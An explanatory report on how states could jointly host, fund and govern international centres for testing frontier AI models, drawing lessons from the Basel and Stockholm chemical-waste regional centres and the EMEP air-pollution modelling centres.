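# How shared international centres for testing frontier AI could be hosted, funded and governed

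## What a pooled technical centre is, and why states want one for AI

A pooled technical centre is a body that several states jointly fund or mandate and whose work all of them may use. States already have such centres for hazardous waste, air pollution and weather forecasting, fields in which many countries need the same measurements or advice and few can produce them alone. Each centre has a host state, the country where it sits, whose laws, budget and visa rules affect what the centre can do for the other states. As of early December 2026, governments do not appear to have founded a pooled centre for testing advanced AI, though several have asked for something close to one.

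Such a centre would test frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because new models keep replacing older ones in this category, the centre would have to test continually and rebuild its tests as models become too capable for them.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the steps in such an evaluation. Evaluators first decide what question they want to answer and choose relevant benchmarks (standard sets of tasks).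 They also decide how to run the model and score its answers, because results obtained under different settings may not be comparable. They then do elicitation, repeatedly adjusting instructions and tools to get the model's best performance, because a test with too little elicitation will understate what a determined user could get the model to do. Throughout, they keep logs and check their own set-up for bugs.

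Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. Without it, an evaluator learns of a danger no sooner than the public does. The developer grants this access, but its home state can block it because the company is bound by that state's law. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the US government blocked American laboratories from giving AISI early access until 11 October 2026.

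### Four ways to share technical work

States can share testing in several ways, all of which can be called "international". They differ in who owns the equipment, who employs the staff, and who may release the results.

| Arrangement | Equipment belongs to | Staff work for | Results are released by |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institute that helps others | One state | That state | That state, within its agreements with developers |
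| Network of national institutes | Each member separately | Each member separately | Each member for its own tests; members together for joint work |
| National institute mandated by a treaty | Usually the host state or its institute | The institute | The institute, on terms that the treaty's members set |
| International organisation with its own laboratory | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, under rules that its members adopt |

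Here, a centre counts as pooled only if it works under a treaty mandate or is run by an international organisation. Norwegian institutes, for example, do part of the measuring and modelling for Europe's air pollution treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs its own laboratories in Austria.

A network and a treaty mandate can both leave every machine in national hands, and they may look similar from outside, but the obligations differ. A network member can decline to test a model, or test it and withhold the results, without breaching any duty to the others. An institute with a treaty mandate ordinarily follows a work programme set by the members and owes them the results.

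The right to release results is harder to settle for AI than for air samples. Canada's AI safety institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, argues for maximum transparency about the purpose and method of an evaluation. But it says evaluators should withhold material such as datasets on chemical, biological or cyber hazards, and details of how to break a model's safeguards. Someone has to decide what to withhold, and the members of a pooled centre would also need to agree, before the first test, whether the work that "all may use" includes the withheld material.

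### What exists now

National institutes do the government testing of frontier models, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links them. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the name change, which dropped the word "safety", as a closer focus on the science of measurement.

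The Network exchanges knowledge, writes guidance and has run some joint tests. It met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first best-practice document, mainly for third-party evaluators. Neither the British announcement of 2025 nor AISI's account of the Seoul meeting mentions a shared laboratory or budget.

Some states also have two-country agreements alongside the Network, many of them with the UK. The earliest, a 2024 memorandum between the US and the UK, predates the Network. Under it, the American and British institutes planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and looked into exchanging personnel (ITPro, *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*). The UK and Germany later agreed to work more closely on research, testing and standards (Government Technology, *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*).

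Under the May 2026 agreement between Australia and the UK, the two countries' institutes aim to share information on AI capabilities and risks, exchange testing practice and conduct joint research. The Australian Government also lists support for the Network among the aims. MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026) adds that the deal includes staff exchanges. Australia benefits from these arrangements, but the laboratory remains British, and a British government could cut its budget or turn it to other work.

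### The case for pooling

The first argument for pooling is that the resources for testing are scarce. France's national institute, INESIA, contributed a paper to the Network's 2026 series on what evaluators should do when they are short of time, computing power, access and expertise. According to AISI's summary, the paper advises them to work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then to start with light tests and go deeper only where those turn up a signal. This is a sensible way to ration resources, and pooling is another response to the same shortage. The shortage seems to affect even large, rich countries, since France has a frontier developer of its own, Mistral, and its institute still thought the subject worth a paper.

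Other states have less testing capacity to ration. Australia belongs to the Network, but the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes its institute as still being established. AISI's partner in Norway is AI Norway, which Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) describes as a hub inside the national digitalisation agency that promotes responsible development and use of AI. Many countries have no such body. There is some sign that countries want help. Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, told reporters in April 2026 that many countries were "extremely interested in working with us" to learn from AISI, Reuters reported. She was speaking for the government that runs AISI, so her remark is weak evidence of how much those countries would pay.

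Then there is duplication. Suppose that $n$ states want the same evaluation of the same model, that building and tuning it costs $B$, and that each run costs $R$ in computing power and staff time. If each state works alone, together they spend $n(B+R)$. A pooled centre that builds the test once and runs it $r$ times, to check that the result is stable, spends $B + rR + C$, where $C$ is the cost of running a joint institution. The saving is

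$$(n-1)B + (n-r)R - C.$$

This is only an illustration, and estimating the saving would require public figures for $B$, $R$ and $C$. Pooling saves money even among a handful of states when a test takes skilled people months to build but is cheap to run, because the first term then dominates. If the test is easy to copy from a published benchmark, $B$ is small and the costs of a joint institution could cancel out the saving.

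The sum also omits a benefit of separate testing. Ten institutes that build their own tests are unlikely all to make the same mistake, whereas a flaw in one shared test will affect each of its $r$ runs. Some duplication is therefore worth paying for, and a pooled centre would need outside checks to replace those it removed. Governments would also still need people who can understand a joint report. A ministry with no AI expertise may not know what to do about one, so a centre for states without capacity would probably have to train people as well as test models.

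The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a blueprint by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several European research institutions for states to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent to develop advanced AI together. The cost argument for pooling also applies fairly well to testing. But states that developed a model together would control it, whereas a testing centre needs permission to test models that belong to others, and pooling resources does not give states that permission.

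### What governments and authors asked for in late 2026

Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finland's president Alexander Stubb made the broadest political call on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York. The text published that day, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries the names of leaders from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. The leaders want companies to submit to mandatory pre-deployment testing and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks. They want governments and regional organisations to ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also invite UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models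 cross capability thresholds.

This falls short of a request for an international laboratory. Access to evaluation and the possible new institution are separate points, and the institution's listed tasks do not include running tests, though "enable verification" might include that. A state could satisfy the point about access by lending its own institute, joining the Network or founding a pooled centre.

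The list of supporters had grown to 21 countries and the Commission a day after the launch, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By 30 October more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), but this figure counts leaders rather than countries, and Finland alone supplied two on the first day. The United States and China were missing at the launch, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The UK was also missing, which Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) found noticeable. Five of the Network's ten members had a name on the first-day list (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore), while France, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US did not. The states asking for trusted evaluation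 were therefore, to a fair degree, not the ones best placed to supply it.

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr come closest to asking for a pooled centre. In a Project Syndicate commentary summarised by PYMNTS, they propose that governments pool resources to strengthen AI safety research institutions and share technical testing facilities. To get companies to agree to testing, they suggest that middle powers, among which they count India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's member states, could admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept pre-deployment testing and independent audits. Those governments might not all keep to that condition if a company threatened to stay away, and LaForge and Orr themselves expect agreement to be difficult.

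About 400 scientists from 34 countries made a narrower request on 13 October, CNA reported. They want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities and to keep a registry of serious incidents, which it could do without running any models.

Companies joined the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), for which President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 participants. The signatories pledged to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and results. They also recognise that the Network can help make methods and results comparable and available across regions. If governments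 carry this out, they will have pooled findings and tools, but testing will stay with the bodies that do it now. The declaration provides no laboratory, staff or budget, and the developers promise to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, and notes that the list is being updated. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits one company, Sakana AI. The three extra governments most likely signed late. However, ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the same nine governments took part in the meeting,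 so the Dutch list may confuse attending with signing. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* does count Japan among the initial endorsers.

The US treasury secretary took part, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks strong enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, made the same objection to Global News, saying that voluntary promises will fail if no regulator follows them up.

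Three days after Paris, ministers from the UK and Norway signed a statement of intent in Oslo. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides for AISI and AI Norway to share best practices on security, testing and evaluation, exchange knowledge of what advanced systems can do, and explore "other opportunities for practical cooperation". These terms are more modest than the press coverage, which described plans to explore joint work on model testing. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and the work depends on available resources. Xinhua reported that Norway's government hopes to follow it with a memorandum of understanding. So in November Norway, which had helped to launch the September call for trusted evaluation, was arranging to learn from another state's institute.

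On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out AI priorities for the UK's 2027 G20 presidency, including a "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico on 4 December, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles. The compact is a proposed agreement on principles and leaves open who would carry out the independent checks.

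## Regional centres under the hazardous waste and chemicals conventions

A regional centre is an institution in one country that a treaty's members have mandated to serve a group of countries. Two environmental treaties rely on such centres. The Basel Convention controls the movement of hazardous waste across borders, and the Stockholm Convention restricts persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things. Members of both are expected to pass laws, keep records and dispose of dangerous material safely. The centres exist to help the many members that have very few specialists.

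The Basel and Stockholm conventions have 23 regional centres between them, according to BRS Conventions' *Regional Centres*, a web page of the secretariat they share with the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals. Fourteen serve the Basel Convention and 17 serve the Stockholm Convention, with eight serving both. The number of Stockholm centres has gradually risen. An older Basel Convention overview lists 15 and a nominee in Indonesia, while the Basel Convention (2023) meeting documents include an evaluation of 16. The number of Basel centres has stayed at 14, although the centre in El Salvador closed and the members chose Panama to replace it.

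The centres mainly train, advise and transfer technology. *Roles and function*, from BCCC-Africa, the coordinating centre for Africa in Nigeria, lists the core functions of all Basel centres as training, technology transfer, information, consulting and awareness raising. In its plan for 2020–2023, BCRC Slovakia, the centre for Central Europe, offered to help the countries it serves manage particular kinds of waste, draft and enforce legislation, and control shipments across borders. In October 2022 the Stockholm centre in Spain worked with the Secretariat on a four-day workshop in Barcelona, funded by Norway and Sweden, where Mediterranean countries discussed how to get better access to scientific information.

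The centres do not inspect waste sites or certify that a country or company complies with the treaties. A government can ignore a centre's advice, and a mistake in a training course does not by itself shut anyone out of a market. States are therefore probably more comfortable relying on a centre in another country than they would be relying on a laboratory there whose findings could delay the release of an AI model.

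### How an institution becomes a regional centre

Article 14 of the Basel Convention provides for regional centres for training and technology transfer, according to the needs of each region. It leaves their funding to voluntary mechanisms, so the members agreed to the centres without promising them a budget. The first centres date from 1995.

A government or an intergovernmental organisation first offers to host a centre. The Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member states that takes a treaty's main decisions, selects the host. The Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, then concludes a framework agreement or memorandum with the host on the Conference's behalf. The host usually assigns the work to an existing institution with relevant expertise. The Basel Convention website describes the resulting centre as an autonomous institution under the authority of the Conference.

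In 2002 the Conference adopted a list of 21 points that a framework agreement should cover, which Basel Convention decision BC-11/13 later reproduced. The agreement should state the centre's legal status, the countries that have consented to use it, who governs it, what the host will contribute and how the signatories will settle disputes. It should also say how long it lasts and how either side can end it. The host should exempt the centre's treaty-funded resources from tax "whenever possible". United Nations privileges and immunities apply, as appropriate, only to a centre inside an intergovernmental institution. One point requires the countries served to approve a business plan before anyone signs the framework agreement, which gives them some leverage at the start.

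The centre in Slovakia was already serving Central and Eastern Europe without an agreement formally establishing it. The Basel Convention (2017) note on the regional centres records that the Secretariat reminded the Slovak government that it was still available to sign one. The same note records new agreements with Argentina and Iran in late 2016. A centre can evidently work for years on goodwill and custom, but the countries it serves then have no agreement to invoke if the host stops paying or gives the institution other work.

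The Stockholm Convention has a simpler procedure. Article 12(4) provides for centres that help developing countries and countries with economies in transition, mostly former communist states, to carry out the treaty. The Conference adopted terms of reference for the centres and for selecting them. A government nominates an institution, which becomes a Stockholm centre when the Conference endorses it, without waiting for a separate agreement. Nominations began in 2007, and the Conference endorsed the first eight centres in 2009.

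The older Basel Convention overview compares the two arrangements:

| | Basel centre | Stockholm centre |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty article | Article 14 | Article 12(4) |
| Status begins | When the host and the Secretariat conclude their agreement | When the Conference endorses the nominee |
| Countries served | Those that choose to use the centre | Those on an indicative list that the centre draws up |
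| Regular oversight | A steering committee | No common rule |
| Funding | The host must contribute; the centre raises the rest | No common rule |

Members have more formal control over a Basel centre than over a Stockholm centre. The host and the countries served sit on the Basel centre's steering committee, with the centre's director and the Secretariat as ex officio members. The committee decides the business plan and oversees the work. But the Basel Convention note records only seven steering committee meetings with the Secretariat present in 2015 and 2016, when there were 14 centres. At least half of the centres therefore went two years without such a meeting, although some committees may have met without the Secretariat. At a Stockholm centre, oversight between Conferences depends on how the institution runs itself, and members control it mainly through the periodic evaluation.

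The Stockholm procedure is faster than the Basel one because no contract has to be negotiated after the Conference decides. It can still be slow, since the Conferences meet only about every two years and a nomination that misses one meeting must wait for the next. Both arrangements cost members little overall because they use existing institutions. The Basel host accepts a written duty to contribute and in return gets a seat on the committee and some standing in its region. A Stockholm host promises less, so it is easier for a host to volunteer, but the countries it serves have less to rely on.

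The 14 Basel centres are spread over several continents, so the members also gave two coordinating centres, in Nigeria and Uruguay, the job of keeping the work of neighbouring centres consistent. The Nigerian centre, BCCC-Africa, describes its mandate as coordinating the centres in Egypt, Senegal and South Africa, partly by training their staff and helping them adopt common standards.

### Plans, reports and money

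Each Basel centre submits a business plan every four years and an activity report every two. Many centres have been late with both. Plans for 2016–2019 were due by the end of September 2015, but three of the 14 centres still had not submitted one by the end of 2016, a year into the period. About three weeks after the deadline for the 2015–2016 activity reports, nine centres had submitted theirs. The hosts of two centres, El Salvador and Russia, were withdrawing or reorganising at the time, which may explain some of the gaps but not all five missing activity reports.

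The host bears most of the cost of running a centre. Under the 21-point list, the host is asked to contribute in cash, in kind or in services. The countries served should contribute "if possible", and the centre is to raise matching funds. A trust fund for technical cooperation, which relies on voluntary payments, can help pay for core functions. In practice the host is likely to provide the premises and regular staff, while training courses and projects depend on donors. According to the overview, the South African centre is the one where the countries served must pay.

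A centre still has to find money for its business plan after the plan is approved. In the Basel Convention's *Technical assistance* decision of 2017, the Conference invited governments and financial institutions "in a position to do so" to help the centres carry out their plans. The Secretariat runs some of its training through the centres, and in 2015 and 2016 the European Union, Germany, Norway and Switzerland paid for this work. A centre's programme therefore consists partly of projects that have no funding yet. A donor that cares about plastic waste can get a plastics project started even if the countries the centre serves would have put old pesticides first.

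The shortage has lasted. SPREP, the intergovernmental environment body in Samoa that serves as the Pacific centre, reported in 2023 that it was still seeking money from the United Nations Environment Programme and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, to help its members carry out the conventions. At the May 2025 Conferences, Nepal cited its limited technical capacity and asked the Secretariat, regional centres and donors for more help, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (2025), a daily report on the talks. Namibia thanked the South African centre for its technical and financial support and asked for it to continue, so at least some countries value the help they get. The South African centre is the one with compulsory contributions from its users, but one delegate's thanks are not enough to show that those contributions are why its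 support was valued.

### How members grade the centres

Each convention has its own criteria for evaluating its centres. The Basel Conference adopted an interim scoring system in decision BC-11/13, with six criteria worth 33 points in total.

| Criterion | Maximum | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying, documenting and carrying out projects | 4 | An example of each |
| Results in capacity-building | 10 | At least 16 activities (8 points) that benefited more than five countries (2 points) |
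| Cooperation with other bodies | 2 | More than one joint activity |
| Raising additional money | 8 | Eight or more donors or sources, or more than 75 per cent of the business plan carried out |
| Efficient, effective and transparent management | 8 | An example of each (4 points), and four plans and reports filed on time (4 points) |
| Working in the region's languages, and in English as required | 1 | One example |

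The evaluator converts the total $s$ into a percentage, $100s/33$. A centre is "excellent" above 90 per cent, "good" from 75, "acceptable" from 60 and "unsatisfactory" below that. Since scores are whole numbers, a centre needs at least 30 points to be excellent, 25 to be good and 20 to be acceptable.

The scoring system is easy to apply, and two evaluators with the same documents should reach similar scores. But it mostly measures how busy a centre is. A centre with 15 capacity-building activities gets four points, while a centre with 16 gets eight. If both have full marks elsewhere, the first scores 29 and is rated "good", and the second scores 33 and is rated "excellent". The scoring table sets no minimum size for an activity, so an afternoon webinar could count for as much as a year-long project. It also includes no points for whether the people trained learned anything or whether their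 country handles its waste better afterwards.

The evidence also comes mostly from the centres. For capacity-building, which carries the most points, the only source listed in the decision is the centre's own activity report. The Conference did ask evaluators to add a section on users' views of the services they received and the gaps they see. That section could correct a flattering report, but it has no points of its own.

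The funding criterion gives a centre as many points for attracting donors as for managing all its activities well and reporting on time. Project money counts because a centre without it cannot help many countries, and the score leaves out money for day-to-day running so that a generous host does not inflate it. But a centre in a region that donors favour will find these points easier to earn. It will probably also find it easier to reach 16 activities, so the same advantage counts twice.

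In 2016 the Secretariat asked all members and centres for their views on the method. Colombia, Honduras and the European Union with its member states commented on the Basel method. The Secretariat then recommended no changes because it found that the method struck an acceptable balance between accurate results and the cost of collecting the information. This is defensible given how little money the whole system has, since more thorough evaluations would need visits and interviews, which would compete with training for funds.

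According to the Basel Convention's *Performance Evaluation of the Regional Centres*, the Conference first evaluated the Basel centres at its twelfth meeting, in 2015, and planned to do so again in 2019 and every four years after that. The Stockholm Convention's *Performance Evaluation of the Regional Centres* reports that the Stockholm Conference evaluated some of its centres in 2013 and all of them in 2015, then adopted the same four-year interval. The two cycles therefore coincide, so the eight joint centres are evaluated under both conventions in the same year.

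In the 2023 round, the Secretariat drafted a report on all 14 Basel centres and 16 Stockholm centres, using their activity reports for 2019–2022. It assessed each centre individually and examined whether the centres could handle procurement for projects. The Conferences adopted a joint decision on the centres in May 2023, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023). The current Basel Convention list still has 14 entries and the Stockholm total has since risen to 17, so the round does not appear to have reduced the number of centres in either network. On a four-year cycle, the next evaluation falls in 2027.

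A centre could in principle lose its status after a poor grade. The Conference could stop endorsing a Stockholm centre, and a Basel framework agreement should contain terms for review, extension and termination. But members have reason to hesitate if a weak centre is the only one in its region, because removing it would leave the countries there without one until another host comes forward.

### Uneven capacity

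A review of how the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions work together gives the clearest official sign that some centres were struggling. According to the Basel Convention note, the reviewers recommended that the Secretariat and each centre identify what the centre lacked and draw up a plan to make it "appropriately resourced and skilled". Recommending this for every centre suggests that they did not think the network was in good order. The Secretariat agreed to take up the recommendation if resources were available.

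Late reports and poor attendance both support this conclusion. Fifteen regional centres sent 33 people in total to the 2025 Conferences, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). If there were 23 centres at the time, about a third sent nobody to the meeting they answer to. Absent centres miss a chance to meet donors and other centres, though travel to Geneva is expensive and they may still do good work at home.

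The Secretariat has tried to hold the network together with fairly modest means. In 2015 and 2016 it organised 23 online meetings and webinars for the centres and brought their directors to Geneva once a year. In December 2015 it also met with the Geneva missions of the host countries to discuss how to make the centres' work easier and more visible. From then on, the missions' diplomats could attend the directors' annual meetings as observers. This keeps host governments interested, which matters when they provide most of the core support. But it also gives them an extra channel to the centres, which the countries that the centres serve do not automatically have.

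The counts of activities and donors do not show whether the centres are effective, because they do not cover what happens after the training ends. To measure a centre's effect, an evaluator would have to compare, for instance, how well countries controlled waste shipments before and after its help, and account for other changes over the same period.

### When a host leaves or changes its mind

In a letter received on 4 November 2016, El Salvador's environment minister informed the Secretariat that the government had decided to end its agreement to host the Basel centre for Central America and Mexico. The agreement allowed this, and the termination took effect on 4 May 2017. The Secretariat's note gives no reason for the decision.

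The Conference was in session in Geneva when the centre closed, but it had no replacement ready. Brazil and Panama had both asked to host a new centre for the subregion, and in the Basel Convention's *Technical assistance* decision the Conference authorised the Secretariat to start a process for handling the requests. The Conference decided to establish the centre in Panama at its next meeting, in May 2019, according to the Basel Convention website. Central America and Mexico therefore had no Basel centre of their own for at least two years, and possibly longer, because a new centre also needs an agreement with its host.

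Panama was convenient in one respect, because it already had a Stockholm centre. The current list shows a joint Basel and Stockholm centre in Panama City. When a host drops out, members can look for a replacement among a second network of centres in the same region, although nobody designed the two networks for that purpose.

Much of the delay arose because the host could leave on six months' notice, while the members could choose a successor only when the Conference met, every two years. A centre could therefore close long before the Conference had a chance to replace it. The agreement could have required longer notice, or the Conference could have given a smaller body the power to appoint a temporary centre. A pause in a regional centre's training work is inconvenient, but other centres can partly cover it. A body that has to test each new AI model before release could not do its job during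 two years without a laboratory.

Russia's case was more complicated. In June 2015 its mission in Geneva told the Secretariat that the environment ministry had given the work of the Basel centre in Moscow to a state research institute, VNII Ekologia. The previous host, a non-profit called the Centre for International Projects, also hosted a Stockholm centre. The Secretariat asked what would happen to the Stockholm centre and reminded Russia that the Basel Convention had a process for establishing a centre. Russia sent a feasibility study on the new institute in March 2016. In June it added that the ministry was preparing a decree on a national coordination centre for the Stockholm Convention, to support a nomination for the Stockholm role.

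The Russian government had treated the choice of institution as its own, while the Secretariat held that a new institution needed the members' approval. The Conference's 2017 decision was closer to the Secretariat's view. It noted that the old centre's activities had ended, treated Russia's choice as a request for a new centre, and authorised the Secretariat to arrange a framework agreement for one. The current list again includes a centre in Moscow. By insisting on procedure, the members kept their formal say over which institutions act on their behalf, but they could not make Russia keep the old one. The Conference's decision came nearly two years after the ministry's announcement.

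In both cases the members were responding to the host's actions. The countries served had agreed to use these centres and had a place on the steering committees, but neither let them keep a centre open against the host's wishes.

### The same model for biodiversity

The Convention on Biological Diversity is the newest user of this model. Since 2024 its members have used regional support centres, which help countries with technical and scientific cooperation. As in the older networks, these centres are existing organisations with a mandate to support governments rather than police them. The Basel and Stockholm Conferences evaluate their own centres every four years. No biodiversity centre has held its mandate that long, so it is too early to tell whether these centres will avoid the older networks' funding problems.

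## Treaty centres that measure, model and respond

The centres for hazardous waste and chemicals mostly train and advise. The centres of the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution calculate how much of the pollution in each country comes from its neighbours. Governments use the results when they negotiate how far each must cut its emissions. This work is more sensitive than training because a result can cost a state money, which also makes these centres a closer parallel to AI testing.

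The five centres belong to EMEP, the convention's joint programme for monitoring air pollutants and working out how they travel across Europe. All are inside existing research institutions or public agencies.

| Centre | Host institution | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Coordinating Centre | NILU, an air research institute in Norway | Coordinates measurements and checks that they are comparable |
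| Meteorological Synthesizing Centre-West (MSC-West) | Norwegian Meteorological Institute | Models sulphur, nitrogen, ozone and fine particles |
| Meteorological Synthesizing Centre-East (MSC-East) | Jožef Stefan Institute, Slovenia; in Moscow until the end of 2023 | Models heavy metals and persistent organic pollutants |
| Centre on Emission Inventories and Projections (CEIP) | Environment Agency Austria | Collects and checks national emission reports |
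| Centre for Integrated Assessment Modelling | International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, Austria | Works out which cuts would meet a target most cheaply |

The programme started with the measuring and modelling centres. According to EMEP's own history, the members added integrated assessment, which compares costs and effects, in 1999. Under the arrangement described in a strategy paper from UNECE (2000), the UN regional commission that provides the convention's secretariat, the centres do the Europe-wide analysis, and national institutes keep their own monitoring and research and work with the centres as partners.

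Two bodies of member states supervise this work. The Steering Body reviews the science and recommends a budget. The Executive Body, where every party to the convention has a seat, approves the budget and work plan at its annual session. Between sessions, task forces led by volunteer countries bring together national experts and centre staff.

### From a national report to a negotiated limit

Suppose country A wants to know how much of the nitrogen falling on its forests comes from farms in country B. Officials in country B first estimate how much ammonia its farms release, based largely on the number of animals and how farmers store and spread manure. They then send CEIP a national total and a map of where the emissions occur.

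CEIP checks whether each national report is complete and its figures are consistent from year to year. Experts from other countries also examine selected reports in depth. Where a country reports nothing usable, CEIP fills the gap with an estimate, because the modellers need emissions figures for the whole area they model. CEIP's *Present state of emission data, review process and data for modellers* (2022), an annual report to the members, covers all three tasks.

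More detailed reporting improves the model but is harder for weak administrations. In 2022 the members were updating their guidelines and dropping the option of reporting emissions in squares of 50 by 50 kilometres. The EU supported the update, but in statements compiled in the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2023), it said it hoped that dropping the option would not create a new barrier for countries in the Western Balkans, Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia.

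Monitoring stations run by national institutes measure what is in the air and rain. The Chemical Coordinating Centre advises on methods and checks the laboratories against one another, so that differences between countries' measurements reflect their air rather than their equipment.

MSC-West then combines the emissions with weather data in a computer model, which calculates where the nitrogen comes down. The modellers compare the results with the station measurements. To find country B's share, they cut its emissions by 15 per cent in the model and run it again. If $D$ is the nitrogen falling on country A in the first run and $D'$ the amount in the second, country B's contribution is roughly

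$$\frac{D-D'}{0.15}.$$

If the first run gives 100 units and the second gives 97, the contribution is 3 divided by 0.15, or 20 units. This is an approximation, because ammonia reacts with other pollutants on the way, so halving the emissions would not exactly halve the effect. The centre repeats the exercise for each country to produce a table of who pollutes whom.

The assessment centre in Austria uses such tables to look for the cheapest way to protect the environment. In simplified form, it chooses an emission level $E_i$ for each country $i$ so as to

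$$\text{minimise } \sum_i C_i(E_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i T_{ij}E_i + b_j \le L_j \text{ for every place } j.$$

Here $C_i$ is country $i$'s cost of cutting emissions to that level, $T_{ij}$ is the share of its emissions that lands in place $j$, $b_j$ is the pollution that place $j$ receives from elsewhere, and $L_j$ is the most pollution it may receive. For an ecosystem, $L_j$ can be the critical load, which is the amount that, as far as scientists know, it can take without significant harm.

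The cheapest plan for Europe can be hard on a particular country. Country B might have to cut its emissions deeply because its farms are upwind of sensitive forests and changes to manure storage are cheap. Its negotiators can legitimately dispute the cost estimates or propose a weaker target. They will find it harder to dispute the starting figure for emissions, since their own government supplied it.

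The results go to the Steering Body, which now meets jointly with the group that studies effects on health and ecosystems. Negotiators in the Working Group on Strategies and Review use the results to prepare commitments, and the Executive Body decides on them. A centre cannot impose limits. Governments agreed to their own reductions in the Gothenburg Protocol, the treaty that limits ammonia and several other pollutants.

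They are now slowly revising that protocol. The Council of the European Union's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2024) records that the EU thought a proposed end date of December 2025 "very tight" when the process began. Recent slides from TFEIP, the task force on emission inventories, show a possible timetable in which the scientists deliver their last results in December 2027 and governments finish a year later. This pace works for EMEP because farms and power stations take years to change. If the members of an AI testing body took four years to act on its results, the models it had tested would no longer be in use.

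Once a limit is in force, a committee of members examines possible cases of non-compliance, but only if someone refers them. In 2022 the EU complained that the secretariat had failed to refer some cases. Good figures do not lead to action if the office that should pass them on is short of staff or reluctant to embarrass a member.

### Why a state might accept a figure it dislikes

EMEP gets its emissions data, measurements and model from different institutions. A government that dislikes a result can dispute any of the three, but it then has to explain why they agree with one another.

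Model results and station measurements do not always agree. UNECE (2005) recorded one such case at the Moscow centre, which modelled heavy metals. When the centre ran its model with the emissions that members had reported, the results did not match the concentrations measured at the stations. Either the reports were wrong or incomplete, or the model handled the metals badly. The Steering Body asked the centre to investigate further with the convention's other technical bodies, including the task force on emission inventories. The centre was also preparing for a review of its model that October. The members were able to question both their own figures and the centre's because the stations provided a third source.

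AI testing has no close equivalent of a rain gauge, because there is no separate physical quantity against which evaluators can check their scores. They can compare scores with each other, and sometimes with what happens after release. A pooled AI centre would therefore have to rely more heavily on repeated tests by different teams.

Open methods also let a sceptical state check the model for itself. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute makes the code of its EMEP model public, and ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, publishes a description of how the model treats chemistry and the removal of pollutants from the air. A ministry that suspects a mistake can hire a modeller to change an assumption and see whether its country's share falls. Countries that cannot find or pay a modeller depend on somebody else checking. Testers of AI models could not be quite as open, since a developer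 could train its model on the published questions.

Members also argue over how to count emissions. Scientists sometimes discover a source of pollution after governments have agreed on a limit, which can put a country in breach of its commitment on paper even though its air is no worse. An adjustment procedure lets the country, subject to expert review, exclude the newly counted emissions when members compare its total with its commitment. In 2023 members considered also applying approved adjustments to projections of future emissions, but the EU objected that this could remove a country's incentive to do more. The procedure lets states legitimately contest a figure without denouncing the scientists, but too many exceptions would make the official total diverge from actual pollution.

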